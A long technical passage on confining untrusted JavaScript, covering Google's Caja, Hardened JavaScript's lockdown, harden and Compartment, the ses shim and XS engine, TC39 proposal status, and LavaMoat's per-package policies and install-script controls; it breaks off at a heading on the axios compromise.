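The JavaScript that browsers ran in 2007 followed a standard from 1999, known as ES3. It was memory-safe, but it had several features that defeat confinement:

- All scripts on a page shared one set of global variables. Through these, any script could reach the page's contents and the user's cookies.
- A script could change almost any object it could reach. This included the *intrinsics*, the built-in objects that all code in one environment shares, such as `Array` and `Object.prototype`. A gadget could replace the function that adds items to arrays with its own version, and would then see every item that the rest of the page added to an array.
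- The functions `eval` and `Function` turned text into running code, which a checker could not inspect in advance.
- Browser makers could add properties to the intrinsics. Some had made `eval` available on nearly every object. The new properties were often invisible to code that listed an object's properties, so Caja could not reliably find them.

The keyword `this` caused the most trouble. When a program calls a function as a method of an object, `this` refers to that object. If the program calls the function by itself, `this` refers to the global object, which gives access to the whole page. The keyword can also expose private data. Suppose an object stores a secret in one property and a value supplied by its creator in another. If the creator supplies a function and then calls it as a method of the object, `this` refers to the object, so the function can read the secret.

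A checker for Java can use declared types to work out which method a call refers to, but JavaScript has no type declarations. In an expression such as `item[name]`, both the object and the property may be unknown until the program runs, so a purely static checker would have to reject the expression, even though ordinary programs use it often.

### How Caja rewrote a program

Caja's translator, the *cajoler*, first rejected programs that used features such as `with`, which makes it unclear which variable a name refers to. It also rejected names ending in two underscores, some of which gave access to browser internals. It then rewrote the remaining programs so that every access to a global variable or property was checked.

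A gadget that keeps score in a game might contain these two lines:

```
score.value = score.value + 1;
panel.setText(score.value);
```

Under the rules that Miller and colleagues give, the cajoler turns them into roughly this:

```
1  ___.loadModule(function (___, IMPORTS___) {
2      var score = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "score");
3      var panel = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "panel");
4      ___.setPub(score, "value", ___.readPub(score, "value") + 1);
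5      ___.callPub(panel, "setText", [___.readPub(score, "value")]);
6  });
```

The three underscores stand for Caja's runtime library, which the page loads first. In the original code, `score` and `panel` are *free variables*, names the code uses without defining. JavaScript would look them up among the page's global variables. Lines 2 and 3 instead look them up in `IMPORTS___`, an object that the host page fills with whatever the gadget is allowed to use. The gadget gets nothing for `document` unless the host has supplied something under that name.

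The rewritten gadget is a function with no free variables, so it starts with access only to what the host passes to it. Two gadgets on the same page can communicate only if the host gives both access to the same mutable object.

Lines 4 and 5 replace each use of a property with a call to the library. Miller and colleagues print the code for these checks in an earlier draft of the specification. `readPub` rejects names that Caja reserves for private data, then looks for a hidden mark that makes the property readable. Plain records and arrays need no mark for the properties they hold themselves. In all other cases `readPub` returns `undefined`. `setPub` makes a similar check before it changes a property, and raises an error if the object is frozen, meaning that no code may change its properties.

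The marks serve the same purpose as Joe-E's list of approved methods, but Caja checks them while the program runs. Caja hides `eval` and `Function`, keeps harmless functions such as `parseInt`, and provides versions of array methods that cannot modify frozen objects. It also keeps `Date` and `Math.random`, which strict capability rules would exclude, because removing them would break many ordinary scripts. `Date` gives gadgets a clock, which makes covert channels easier to use, and a poor implementation of `Math.random` could let one gadget signal to another.

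Caja dealt with `this` by making methods work only on the objects they belonged to. The rules were complicated, and the team recommended Cajita, a smaller version of the language without `this`, for new code. Researchers later proved that a small language based on Caja isolates untrusted code.

To display anything, a gadget needs the *DOM*, a tree of objects that represents a page's contents and lets scripts read and change them. A script can get from any object in the tree to the rest of the page, just as a Java program can use `getParentFile()` to get from one file to the rest of the disk. Caja therefore gave gadgets wrappers that exposed only their own part of the page. In notes published by OWASP, a web-security organisation, Jasvir Nagra of the Caja team describes first finding a subset of JavaScript with no access to global authority, and then handing out selected parts of the DOM.

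The cajoler also turned a gadget's HTML into JavaScript that built the same elements. West (2008), in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, objected after seeing a simple search form become a series of JavaScript calls. Once cajoled, the form no longer appeared in a browser with JavaScript turned off.

### ADsafe and FBJS

Two other systems of the period, ADsafe and FBJS, relied more than Caja on restricting what developers could write. Doug Crockford designed ADsafe for advertisements. It was a narrower subset of JavaScript than Caja, and a site could check an advertisement without rewriting it. ADsafe also influenced the design of Cajita. FBJS was Facebook's restricted JavaScript for applications on its pages. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (Keil and Thiemann, 2016) classes both as subsets that a tool can verify before the code runs. *Sandboxing Javascript* (Desmet and Nikiforakis)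 compares their drawbacks with Caja's. Existing scripts didn't work under ADsafe or FBJS, so developers had to write new ones. Caja accepted more existing code, but each script had to pass through a server that rewrote it, so a browser could no longer fetch it directly from its author.

### What strict mode changed

The next version of the JavaScript standard, ECMAScript 5, came out in 2009. Miller worked on the committee that wrote the standard while Caja was in development, and *Google Caja* credits Miller's advocacy for one new function, `Object.freeze`. The function makes an object's properties unchangeable. The browser enforces this, so a sandbox that freezes the intrinsics no longer has to check every assignment to them.

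The standard also introduced *strict mode*, which a script or function can switch on. In strict mode, a plain function call sets `this` to `undefined` instead of the global object. The `with` statement is an error. Trying to change a read-only property raises an exception, whereas ES3 silently ignored the attempt. Caja had needed its own checks or rewriting to get all of these behaviors.

In browsers with strict mode, Caja could run most guest code almost unchanged. The runtime library hid or froze the dangerous built-ins and supplied the guest's global variables. The team called this layer Secure ECMAScript, or SES, and it later became Hardened JavaScript. Strict mode did not restrict the DOM, so Caja kept its DOM wrappers. For older browsers, the team kept a rewriting mode that imitated the new standard using features of the old one. In a February 2014 discussion, *Dropping JsonML support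 in the Closure Compiler* (Lenz, 2014), Kevin Reid mentioned that the cajoler, Caja's rewriter, was already deprecated.

### What Caja cost

People who worked on Caja disagreed about how much it slowed programs down. When Power (2020), in *Caja performance recommendations*, asked about putting some 20 outside components on one page, Reid answered that SES significantly slowed JavaScript and that the HTML and CSS sandbox had to run a lot of its own code. Miller replied that both the old and the new version of SES had negligible overhead. Neither gave measurements. Reid's answer is more relevant to a page with many components, because Miller's claim covers only SES, while most of Reid's advice concerned whole components with a visible interface.

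The older rewriting mode was even slower, because it could turn every property access into a function call, as in the example above. Cajita also lacked `this`, so each new object needed its own copy of every method, a problem that *Cajita optimization strategy proposal* (2008) aimed to fix. A graph of a thousand points, with three methods per point, would need three thousand functions, whereas in ordinary JavaScript the points would share three.

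No figures for code size seem to have been published either, but the two-line gadget grew to six lines, and the page also had to download the runtime library. Caja's replacement for `eval` had to translate code inside the browser, and Miller and colleagues made it accept only Cajita because a translator for all of Caja would have been too large a download. Bruant (2013), in *A lighter, more easily deployable version of Caja*, thought that the rewriting server and the runtime checks were discouraging web developers, and asked for a version without them for guest code that was not malicious.

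Caja also supported new browser features only after someone had tamed them. It never supported WebGL, which browsers use for 3D graphics. When Bombach (2016) asked what would work, in *Can Caja still be used in production?*, Reid could not give a general answer because support varied by feature.

### Who used it

Yahoo adopted Caja in 2008 for third-party applications in My Yahoo! and Yahoo! Mail. Ben Laurie, one of Caja's designers, said this gave it 275 million users (quoted in Willison 2008). That number counts users of Yahoo's services, many of whom may never have opened one of these applications. Google built a demonstration for Wave, its tool for shared documents, in which users could embed live programs in a document and put further documents inside those programs. Google cancelled Wave two days after the team presented the demonstration.

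Google Apps Script used Caja for longer. It lets people automate Google's office programs and add web interfaces to them, and Caja confined the scripts in those interfaces. In December 2014 Google announced an alternative that used iframes. In *Google Apps Script*, Gupta (2015) told developers to use only iframes from then on because they made interfaces faster and could do more. According to Google's *Enum SandboxMode*, the rewriting version of Caja ended in December 2015 and the strict-mode version in July 2016. Google says the iframe version has "many fewer restrictions" and runs fastest.

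### The flaws

Some of the reported flaws were mistakes in taming. *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31* (Reid, 2016) describes an optional wrapper for one of Google's own libraries that did not check its arguments well enough, so a guest could call functions belonging to the host page. The null directory in Java's `File` constructor was the same kind of oversight, but the Joe-E team noticed it in time.

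A more serious flaw came from changes to JavaScript. Browsers had added new ways to run code from text, including the `import` expression, and SES did not account for them. *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14* (Reid, 2017) called the flaw "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox". The 2008 specification had already listed the uncontrolled growth of the language as a danger. To prevent this from happening again, the team returned to parsing and rewriting all guest code, so that anything outside the known subset would fail. Strict mode had removed most of the need to rewrite old features, but it could not protect against features added later.

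The third kind of flaw was in how Caja handled HTML. Caja renamed disallowed elements so that they could stay on the page but have no effect. Renaming some elements changed how the browser parsed the text inside them, which let unfiltered markup through. *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019) described this as a complete breach of the DOM sandbox, though programs that gave guests no access to the DOM were safe.

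In these cases, the wrapper, the model of the language and the HTML filter each gave guest code more access than the team intended. The guest code did not forge any references or break the rules by which references spread. All three components belonged to the trusted computing base, which in Caja's case had to include an accurate and current description of everything a browser could do.

By design, Caja also did not prevent denial-of-service attacks. Object-capability rules limit what code can reach but don't restrict how long it runs. *Does Caja protect against browser DoS?* (Quick Bear, 2011) showed that a cajoled script could keep opening message boxes until the user closed the tab.

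### Why Google ended the project

Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021. According to its notice, nobody had actively maintained the project or kept it up to date with web security research, and as a result Google's engineers and outsiders had reported vulnerabilities. Google advised users to switch to its Closure library for sanitizing HTML and CSS, but did not name a replacement for running third-party scripts and exchanging objects with them.

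One could conclude that the idea had failed. Two complete breaches within two years are a bad record for a sandbox, and Google, which knew the technology best, had already replaced Caja in its own product. By 2020 even Reid advised against Caja for new projects and called sandboxed iframes "much more robust and efficient" for components that don't interact closely with the page.

The dates fit better with neglect. *Status of other sources of SES?* (Stay, 2019) observed that Caja's code had changed very little since 2014. The two breaches came in 2017 and 2019, and the 2017 flaw arose from features that browsers had only recently added. Google moved Apps Script to iframes for speed and features, reasons it gave before either breach. Browser makers had meanwhile improved iframes, which they maintained at no cost to the websites that used them.

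But the neglect was so damaging because someone had to examine every new feature of JavaScript, HTML and the DOM before Caja could safely run guests in a browser that supported it. A company would pay for that work only if it needed something iframes could not provide, and few did. One that did was the German newspaper Welt, which wanted to run widgets written by students on its front page. Bombach, a developer there, found that about eight iframes made the site sluggish on phones, and the widgets also had to change size and communicate with the page around them. Reid agreed that these could be good reasons to use Caja, but warned that it was "inherently fairly heavyweight" too.

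## Frozen built-ins and compartments: Hardened JavaScript

Iframes can separate a widget from the rest of a web page, but they don't suit a text formatter that a program calls thousands of times. Hardened JavaScript, which grew out of Caja's strict-mode layer, lets such code run next to its host and share objects with it. To make this safe, it first has to fix a flaw in JavaScript, which lets any code change the built-in objects shared by all code in the same environment.

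### One set of built-ins for all code

JavaScript looks up most methods on a *prototype*, an object from which other objects inherit. The array `[1, 2]` has no `push` method of its own. The engine finds `push` on `Array.prototype`, one of the intrinsics, from which every array in the environment inherits. The array attack that Caja had to prevent therefore takes only a few lines:

```
const push = Array.prototype.push;
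Array.prototype.push = function (...items) {
    sendToAttacker(items);
    return push.apply(this, items);
};
```

The new `push` still adds the items to the array, so the program carries on as before.

In a related attack, *prototype pollution*, the attacker adds a property to `Object.prototype`, and nearly every object in the program then appears to have it. A library that checks for an optional setting, such as which command shell to use, may find the attacker's value. Security researchers often ask maintainers to protect individual libraries against this. One Node.js maintainer, writing in *Adventures in Nodeland*, turns these requests down because a polluted prototype can do damage in many other places.

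In Conffab's recorded talk *Hardened JavaScript*, Kris Kowal, an engineer at the smart-contract company Agoric, traces the fault to the original purpose of browsers. A browser had to protect its user from a website's code, and if that code spoiled its own environment, it harmed nobody else. But Kowal estimates that perhaps 3% of a modern JavaScript program is new code and 97% is dependencies, any of which can spoil the environment for the rest.

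One remedy is to give each piece of code its own *realm*, which is a global object with a separate set of intrinsics. Every iframe has one, and Node.js can create them too. The *Draft Proposal for SES (Secure EcmaScript)* from TC39, the JavaScript standards committee, explains that this doesn't work for small components because copying all the intrinsics for each one takes too many resources. An array passed from one realm to another also fails the test `list instanceof Array` there, because each realm has its own `Array`. Hardened JavaScript instead keeps a single set of intrinsics and freezes it.

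### `lockdown()`: repairing and freezing the intrinsics

The host program calls `lockdown()` once, as early as possible. The function first removes any property of the intrinsics that isn't on its list of allowed properties, in case a browser maker has added something dangerous. It then restricts features that would let one piece of code observe another or learn about the machine. For example, it hides an error's record of function calls and replaces methods that reveal the user's language settings. Finally, it freezes all the intrinsics, so the attack on `push` raises an error.

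One repair closes a complete escape route. In ordinary JavaScript, every function leads to the built-in `Function` through its `constructor` property, and `Function` turns text into code that runs with access to the global object. Suppose a host gives a guest a harmless function `f`. The guest could write this:

```
f.constructor('return globalThis')()
```

The result is the host's own global object and everything in it. After `lockdown()`, the `constructor` property points to a dummy that only throws an error.

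`lockdown()` has to find every intrinsic, including some that no global variable refers to. One example is the prototype of asynchronous functions, which any program can reach by writing an asynchronous function and getting its prototype. If `lockdown()` missed it, all guests would share an object that they could change.

`lockdown()` leaves objects such as `fetch`, which sends network requests, in the initial global scope, so the host keeps all its own powers. `lockdown()` can't undo what earlier code has done, and a package that runs first could alter the built-ins it relies on. *SES*, the documentation of the software that implements Hardened JavaScript for browsers and Node.js, therefore counts everything that runs before the call as part of the trusted computing base. It also recommends loading that software in a separate script tag, because a compromised build tool could tamper with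 it.

### `harden()`: protecting the program's own objects

`lockdown()` freezes only the objects built into JavaScript, so a host that shares its own object with several guests has to protect that object too. `Object.freeze` isn't enough, because it fixes only the properties of a single object. The object's methods are themselves objects, and their properties can still be changed.

`harden(object)` freezes the object and everything reachable from it through properties and prototypes. Code that holds the object can then read its data and call its methods, but cannot replace a method to deceive other code that holds it.

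A hardened object can still change in ways its methods allow. `harden()` doesn't reach variables inside functions, so a hardened bank account's balance can still change. Collections such as `Map` and `Set` also stay changeable, because they don't keep their contents in properties. Two guests who share a hardened `Map` can therefore use it to pass messages.

### `Compartment`: a separate global object

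A compartment runs code with its own global object. This contains the language's built-ins and nothing from the browser or Node.js, so there is no `window`, `fetch`, `require` or `process`. The host adds whatever endowments it wants the guest to have:

```
const guest = new Compartment({
    globals: { print: harden(console.log) },
    __options__: true
});
guest.evaluate("print('Hello')");
```

The `__options__` line selects this form of the constructor instead of an older one. The guest can only compute and print. It can create more code with `eval` and `Function`, but each compartment has its own versions of these, which run the new code in that same compartment. The guest can also create compartments inside its own, but it can give them only powers that it has or can build from those it has.

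Two compartments share the frozen intrinsics, so an array from one is still an array in the other. Kowal's talk illustrates the convenience of this with a database that accepts queries written in JavaScript, such as `item.price > 50 && item.size == 8`. If the database ran these with plain `eval`, a customer could delete every table by sending `database.dropAllTables()`. Kowal's version turns the query into a function inside a compartment and passes it one hardened item at a time. The query can read the item without copying or converting it, but `database` is not defined inside the compartment.

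A compartment also controls imports. When the guest imports a module by name, a function the host wrote determines what the guest gets. A text formatter that imports Node.js's file-system module might receive the real one, a version limited to a single directory, or an error.

### Why guests get no clock and no random numbers

By default, a compartment lacks the current time and `Math.random`. Neither lets a guest change anything outside, but both can carry information.

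With an accurate clock, a guest can measure how long other code takes and sometimes work out what it was doing, including what secret data it was handling. `Math.random` produces its numbers from a hidden state that advances with each call. A guest that works out the sequence can tell when another guest has drawn a number, because that number is missing from its own results. Two guests can use this to communicate, and one can use it to spy on the other.

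A host can supply both as endowments. The Hardened JavaScript website says that many guests will need timers, and recommends giving them to only one party per process and keeping confidential information out of that process. The host also has to withhold `SharedArrayBuffer`, a block of memory that several threads can use at once, because one thread can repeatedly increment a number in it and the others can read that number as a clock.

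This default is stricter than Caja's. According to TC39's draft, most hosts aren't concerned with hidden channels of this kind.

### A counter with two guests

TC39's draft illustrates the three parts with a shared counter that one plug-in may only increase and another may only decrease. In the version here, one guest can add to the count and the other can read it:

```
1   import 'ses';
2   lockdown();
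3
4   function makeCounter() {
5       let count = 0;
6       return harden({
7           increment() { count += 1; },
8           read() { return count; }
9       });
10  }
11
12  const counter = makeCounter();
13  const writer = new Compartment({
14      globals: { increment: counter.increment }, __options__: true
15  });
16  const reader = new Compartment({
17      globals: { read: counter.read }, __options__: true
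18  });
19  writer.evaluate(writerCode);
20  reader.evaluate(readerCode);
```

Only the two functions on lines 7 and 8 can reach the variable `count`. Lines 14 and 17 give each guest one of these functions instead of the whole counter.

| What the guest tries | Writer | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| `increment()` | Adds one | Fails, because the name doesn't exist |
| `read()` | Fails, because the name doesn't exist | Returns the count |
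| `count = 1000` | Fails | Fails |
| Replacing `Array.prototype.push` | Fails | Fails |
| `fetch('https://example.com')` | Fails | Fails |
| An endless loop | Stops both guests and the host | Stops both guests and the host |

The writer can still send the reader a message by choosing how many times to call `increment`. The host allowed this by connecting the two guests to the same counter. The reader has no way to reply, so the counter is a one-way channel like `writeUp` and `readDown` in E.

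Now suppose the programmer leaves out `harden()` on line 6. The count itself is still safe, but the functions are now objects that guests can change. The writer could run this:

```
increment.call = function () { /* the writer's own code */ };
```

Programs often invoke a function through its `call` method. If the host later calls `counter.increment` this way, it runs the writer's code and passes its arguments to the writer. If the host also gives `increment` to a third guest, that guest and the writer can exchange messages by setting and reading properties on the function. If several guests hold the whole counter, one of them can replace `read` with a function that always returns zero. Using `Object.freeze` on line 6 would prevent only the replacement of `read`.

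`harden()` also doesn't protect data that a function returns. Van Cutsem (2022), in *A Practitioner’s guide to Hardened JavaScript*, builds a log that one guest may write to and another may read. Its `read` method returns the array that stores the log's messages. The reader can erase the log by setting that array's length to zero, even though the log object is hardened. The method has to return a copy instead. The counter doesn't have this problem because its `read` method returns a number.

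Hosts need more care when guests pass objects to them, because a guest can supply a *proxy*, an object that runs a function of the guest's choosing whenever someone reads one of its properties. In E's mint, no other code could run between the withdrawal and the deposit. If a JavaScript version read a property of a guest's object between those steps, the guest could call the mint again before the deposit. Freezing the object doesn't prevent this. A proxy for a frozen object has to return the same value every time, but, as TC39's *Stabilize, and other integrity traits* points out, it can still run code first. The host can copy the guest's data before it starts, or use promises to handle the guest's objects in a later turn, as E's `<-` does.

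### How `ses` works on ordinary engines

The npm package `ses` is a *shim*, a library that supplies a proposed language feature on engines that don't have it. Its versions of `lockdown()` and `harden()` mostly use features that engines already have, such as `Object.freeze`. Compartments are harder to supply, because JavaScript has no direct way to run code with a different global object but the same intrinsics.

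The package gets around this with scope capture. It wraps the guest's code in two `with` statements, roughly like this:

```
1  with (catchAll) {
2      with (guestGlobal) {
3          (function () {
4              'use strict';
5              // the guest's code runs here
6          })();
7      }
8  }
```

A `with` statement makes JavaScript look for names among the properties of an object. When the guest uses a name that it hasn't defined, the engine looks first in `guestGlobal`, which holds the compartment's built-ins and endowments. If the name isn't there, the engine tries `catchAll`, a proxy that stops the search before it reaches the host's real global object. Strict mode bans `with` inside the guest's code, but the package can use it in the wrapper, which is outside the strict part. The proxy has to stop every kind of name, but according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32792*, versions of the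 package before 1.12.0 let guests see variables that a web page had declared with `let`, `const` or `class` at the top level of a script.

Scope capture affects only names, but some JavaScript syntax has effects without looking up a name. The expression `import('fs')` loads a module directly, which is how guests could break out of Caja in 2017. The package therefore checks the guest's source text before running it and rejects anything that looks like an import expression or an HTML-style comment, which some JavaScript parsers skip and others read as code. Both checks match patterns in the text, so a harmless program can be rejected because `import(` appears in one of its strings. A parser could tell the difference, but the maintainers leave one out because it would slow programs down.

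Module syntax differs from that of ordinary scripts, so modules need a parser. A companion package, `@endo/module-source`, translates each module into a script that `ses` can run.

These methods require `ses` to account for all of JavaScript's syntax. According to its documentation, `ses` assumes an engine that follows the 2021 standard and adds no syntax that would give guests an object they can change. Its maintainers therefore have to keep up with the language, as Caja's did, but they have less to track because `ses` doesn't try to tame HTML or the DOM.

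The package also needs the engine's own `eval`, which many websites switch off to guard against injected scripts. Such sites can supply modules as ready-made functions, but then whoever prepares those functions must make sure they are confined.

### XS, an engine with compartments built in

XS is Moddable's JavaScript engine for small devices. Moddable's *XS Compartment* (2022) describes how XS implements compartments in the engine itself. Each compartment has its own `Compartment`, `Function` and `eval`, and all compartments on one XS machine share the other built-ins. Because the engine tracks which compartment a piece of code belongs to, it can direct an `import` to the right place without wrapping or searching the source. The host must still prevent guests from changing what they share.

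Moddable uses compartments to let people who own a device run their own scripts on it. Its JavaScript engine, XS, can also save a running program and resume it later, possibly on another machine, which is useful to Agoric.

The two implementations began with different interfaces. Hardened JavaScript's *SES 1.6.0 improves compatibility with XS* describes how `ses` adopted a new form of the constructor and kept the old one working. The `__options__` line in the examples above dates from that release. The project intended to make the line unnecessary in version 2.0.0, but the documentation for version 2.3.0 still includes it.

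### What JavaScript programs have to give up

Compartments run only strict-mode code, so old scripts fail if they depend on `with` or on the older behavior of `this`. Programs also can't patch the built-ins after the call to `lockdown()`. Websites have long used such patches to add new language features to old browsers. They can still apply them before the call, but they have to trust the code that does it. Import expressions work in modules, where the compartment's own loader handles them, but not in scripts that the host passes to `evaluate`. There are also smaller losses for users. For example, the usual method for comparing text no longer follows the alphabetical order of the user's language.

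Most failures have another cause, the *override mistake*. The following code uses a common older style for defining a kind of object:

```
Object.freeze(Object.prototype);

function Song(title) {
    this.title = title;
}

Song.prototype.toString = function () {
    return 'Song: ' + this.title;
};
```

The last statement is meant to give songs their own `toString` method, but the assignment fails even though it doesn't modify the frozen `Object.prototype`. `Song.prototype` inherits `toString` from `Object.prototype`, and freezing made that property read-only. Since ECMAScript 5, an assignment fails if the object inherits a read-only property of the same name. In strict mode the assignment throws an error. Otherwise it silently does nothing, and songs keep the inherited method.

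Newer code that uses classes or object literals still works, because these define properties instead of assigning to them, and the rule applies only to assignment. Authors can repair older code with `Object.defineProperty`, and according to the `ses` documentation, library authors are generally willing to make the change.

The package also works around the mistake for the built-in properties that most often cause trouble. It replaces each one with two functions, one that runs when code reads the property and one that runs when code assigns to it. When code assigns to the property on an object that inherits it, the second function creates a new property on that object, as the programmer intended, so the `Song` example can run after `lockdown()`. The package covers only a limited set of properties by default, because the technique is slow and other code can detect it, but a stricter setting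 covers more.

Nobody seems to have measured how many npm packages still run after `lockdown()`. The maintainers write that "most" existing libraries do, and they keep a public list of exceptions. TC39's *Stabilize* proposal, whose champions include people who work on Hardened JavaScript, attributes the vast majority of failures to the override mistake. That is credible because these engineers run large applications under `lockdown()` and have to fix what breaks, but it isn't a count. A library that works today can also stop working after a minor update, since few authors test with frozen intrinsics.

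### From Google to Endo

After Caja, Miller continued this work at Agoric, which derived its version of SES from Caja and from Locker Service, Salesforce's system for running third-party code. The newer version added compartments and accepted more recent JavaScript features.

The software is now part of Endo, an open-source platform. According to the project's description, *Endo*, most Node.js libraries run on it unmodified, except those that patch built-ins. Endo also extends object references across a network with promises and queued messages, much as E did. Agoric uses Hardened JavaScript to confine smart contracts, and the makers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask use it in a tool called LavaMoat to restrict npm packages.

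The *ses* page on Socket, a company that monitors open-source packages, lists 2.3.0 as the current version, last updated on 13 August 2026, with about 168,000 downloads a week. Build systems probably account for many of those downloads, so the number of projects using it is likely much smaller. This version's documentation adds a note that compartments can't stop a guest from using up the memory they all share.

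### Where the standards proposals stand

All three parts of Hardened JavaScript are at Stage 1 of TC39's process in the latest records, and there is no sign that any of them has moved since. Stage 1 means the committee has agreed only to spend time on a problem. At Stage 2 it expects the feature to become part of the language in some form, and at Stage 3 the design is ready for engines to implement. Stage 4 proposals join the standard.

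| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SES, now called Hardened JavaScript | Add `lockdown()` and `harden()` | 1 |
| Compartments | Add compartments, or a module loader on which to build them | 1 |
| Stabilize | Exempt suitably frozen objects from the override mistake and stop proxies from running code when read | 1 |
| Private fields and non-extensible objects | Stop code from adding hidden fields to an object closed to new properties | 3 |

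Miller and Chip Morningstar asked for comments on a draft standard for Secure EcmaScript (SES) in March 2016 (MarkM, 2016). As of April 2024, the proposal's files had last been changed in February 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Draft proposal for SES (Secure EcmaScript)*. According to its tracker entry, Farias's *Compartments* reached Stage 1 in April 2020 and was last changed in December 2022.

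Part of the delay comes from the proposals' champions reorganizing them several times. In the forum thread *What is the current status of SES, tinySES and Jessie?*, Kowal described the original SES proposal as "very stale". Work on it had led to ShadowRealm, a separate proposal that gives code a fresh realm with its own intrinsics. The champions then planned to reduce Compartments to a module loader and propose `lockdown()` and `harden()` afterwards. They wanted to try out the interfaces in `ses` and XS first. Trying them out first is sensible because the committee can hardly remove a feature once websites depend on it, but it also makes the standard less urgent, since anyone who wants compartments can already install them.

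The module loader then became tied to other proposals. Kowal's *Module Harmony Dependency Graph* (2022) divides Compartments into layers and links them to other planned changes to modules. Committee members working on these changes formed a group to keep the designs consistent. The loader also has to respect the rules websites use to restrict what code a page may run, even though compartments exist to run code that arrives as text. In June 2022, Kowal hoped to have a proposal ready for Stage 2 by the committee's next meeting (*TC39 Compartments on Matrix*, 2022), but the tracker shows no advance to that stage.

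Correcting the override mistake could break existing websites. Stabilize's champions know of no production code that relies on the rule on purpose, and would prefer to change it for the whole language. TC39 tried this once but withdrew the change after experiments found code that depended on the rule by accident. Stabilize would avoid the problem by applying the new behavior only to objects that a program has explicitly marked. But participants in a discussion opened by ljharb disagreed about whether the correction belongs in a proposal that otherwise makes frozen objects stricter.

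The related proposals that have advanced also help people who have no interest in confining code. The Stage 3 proposal, TC39's *Disallow Adding New Private Fields to Non-extensible Objects*, closes a gap in freezing and would also help engine makers, who want fixed object layouts so that code runs faster. In June, Minor (2026) announced in *Intent to prototype and ship* that Firefox 153 would let programs import a module's source without running it. Browsers need this for WebAssembly, a format for compiled code, and a host could use the same mechanism to fetch a guest's module and run it later in a compartment.

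## Authority per package and per contract: LavaMoat and Agoric

A compartment starts with only the language's built-ins, so someone has to decide what else to put in it. A programmer can do this by hand for one plug-in, but an application may depend on hundreds of packages that its developers have never read. LavaMoat drafts a list of permissions for each package for a person to check. Agoric isolates contracts rather than packages. People can trade through a contract without trusting each other or its author, because the contract never holds their money.

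### A policy for every package

MetaMask is a wallet that runs in the browser and holds the keys to its users' money. A malicious package with the wallet's full authority could steal those keys, so the MetaMask team created LavaMoat to limit each package's authority.

As LavaMoat's *Using Policies* explains, the tool crawls the application's dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, without running them. It works out which global variables, Node.js modules and other packages each one uses, and writes the result to a file named `policy.json`. The policy doesn't restrict the application's own code. This entry, with its lines in a different order from the guide's example, covers entropoetry, a package that the application uses through another one called some-package:

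```
"some-package>entropoetry": {
    "builtin": {
        "zlib": true,
        "assert": true,
        "buffer.Buffer": true
    },
    "globals": {
        "process.exitCode": "write",
        "console": true
    },
    "packages": {
        "some-package>entropoetry>bn.js": true
    }
}
```

Under `builtin`, entropoetry may load two Node.js modules, `assert` and `zlib`, and one part of a third. Under `globals`, it may use the console and set the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. The value `true` allows only reading, and LavaMoat uses the explicit value `"write"` so that reviewers notice write access. Under `packages`, entropoetry may import only bn.js. The entry doesn't list the file-system or network modules, so entropoetry can't load them.

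The dotted names are a form of attenuation. When entropoetry loads `buffer`, it receives an object whose only property is `Buffer`. The long package name gives the shortest path from the application to the package. If an attacker adds a second package named entropoetry elsewhere in the tree, it has a different path and doesn't inherit these permissions.

JavaScript programs can compute the name of a property or module while they run, so the analysis sometimes misses a permission that a package needs. The package then fails until a developer adds the permission to a second file, `policy-override.json`. Developers can also use this file to remove permissions, but denying one part of an object, such as `a.b`, has no effect if the policy allows the whole object `a`. To block `a.b`, the developer has to deny `a` and list the parts to allow.

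### What the reviewer has to notice

A policy records what the packages already do, so if one of them is malicious when LavaMoat first scans it, the policy may grant the access the malware needs. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* warns that the initial policy provides no security on its own, and that the protection comes from reviewing it and every later change. When a dependency changes, the developer regenerates the policy and compares it with the old one, which makes it easy to spot, for example, a text formatter that has started to use `fetch`.

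Other dangers are harder to see. A package with no file permission may import another package that has it, so the reviewer has to follow the `packages` entries to learn the first package's authority. In a browser, permission to use only `document.createElement` looks narrow, but the function returns a page element, and any element gives access to the page's global object through `ownerDocument.defaultView`. Many packages use Node.js's `process` object only to read settings from `process.env`, but code with access to the object can also load modules and start other programs.

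Even the entropoetry entry carries a risk, because Node.js takes memory for buffers from a shared pool and every buffer exposes a reference to the whole pool. A package with access to `buffer.Buffer` might therefore read a secret that another package has placed there. The guide recommends keeping secrets in typed arrays, which don't share a pool, or setting the pool's size to zero early in the program.

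### How LavaMoat enforces the policy

When the application starts, LavaMoat freezes the intrinsics and gives each package its own compartment, with the globals and imports that the policy lists. It then destroys as many references as it can on the real global object, a step called scuttling. If the application accidentally gives a package access to that object, little remains there for the package to use.

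On Node.js, a developer runs the application once with the option `--autopolicy`, inspects the resulting file and then runs the application normally. In browsers, where websites often forbid the `eval` that compartments rely on, LavaMoat inserts the compartments when a bundler combines the application's packages for release. It supports Browserify and, in beta, Webpack 5.

LavaMoat's guides give no figures for how much it slows a program and cite no outside audit. LavaMoat's *Changelog* records a fix to the enforcement code in version 11.1.2, from 13 May 2026, described as "move dependency execute after policy check". The wording suggests that LavaMoat could previously run a package before checking whether the policy allowed it, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could have exploited this.

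### The separate control on install scripts

The policy applies only while the application runs under LavaMoat. An npm package can also contain install scripts, which run earlier and with the full authority of whoever installs it. LavaMoat's *Protect dependency installation process with allow-scripts* describes a second tool for these. It turns off all install scripts in the package manager and then runs only those on a list in the project's `package.json`:

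```
"allowScripts": {
    "keccak": true,
    "core-js": false
}
```

If a package that isn't on the list has an install script, the tool stops with an error until the developer decides whether to allow it. Turning off install scripts does not prevent one related attack, in which a package declares a command with the same name as a program on the developer's machine. A script that calls the program may then run the package's command instead. An experimental option in the tool blocks such commands unless the developer has approved them.

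Package managers have since built in similar controls. pnpm began blocking install scripts by default in January 2025, according to *Install script allowlists* (Nesbitt, 2026). npm followed with version 12, which *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reported as generally available on 8 July 2026. The change also blocks packages that compile native code during installation, so projects that rely on them have to approve them first (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026).

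By default, npm ties each approval to the version the developer reviewed. LavaMoat's list contains only package names, so if an attacker hijacks a listed package, the next release can run its script. But npm also has an `approve --all` command, which approves every waiting script, whether or not anyone has read it.

### The axios compromise

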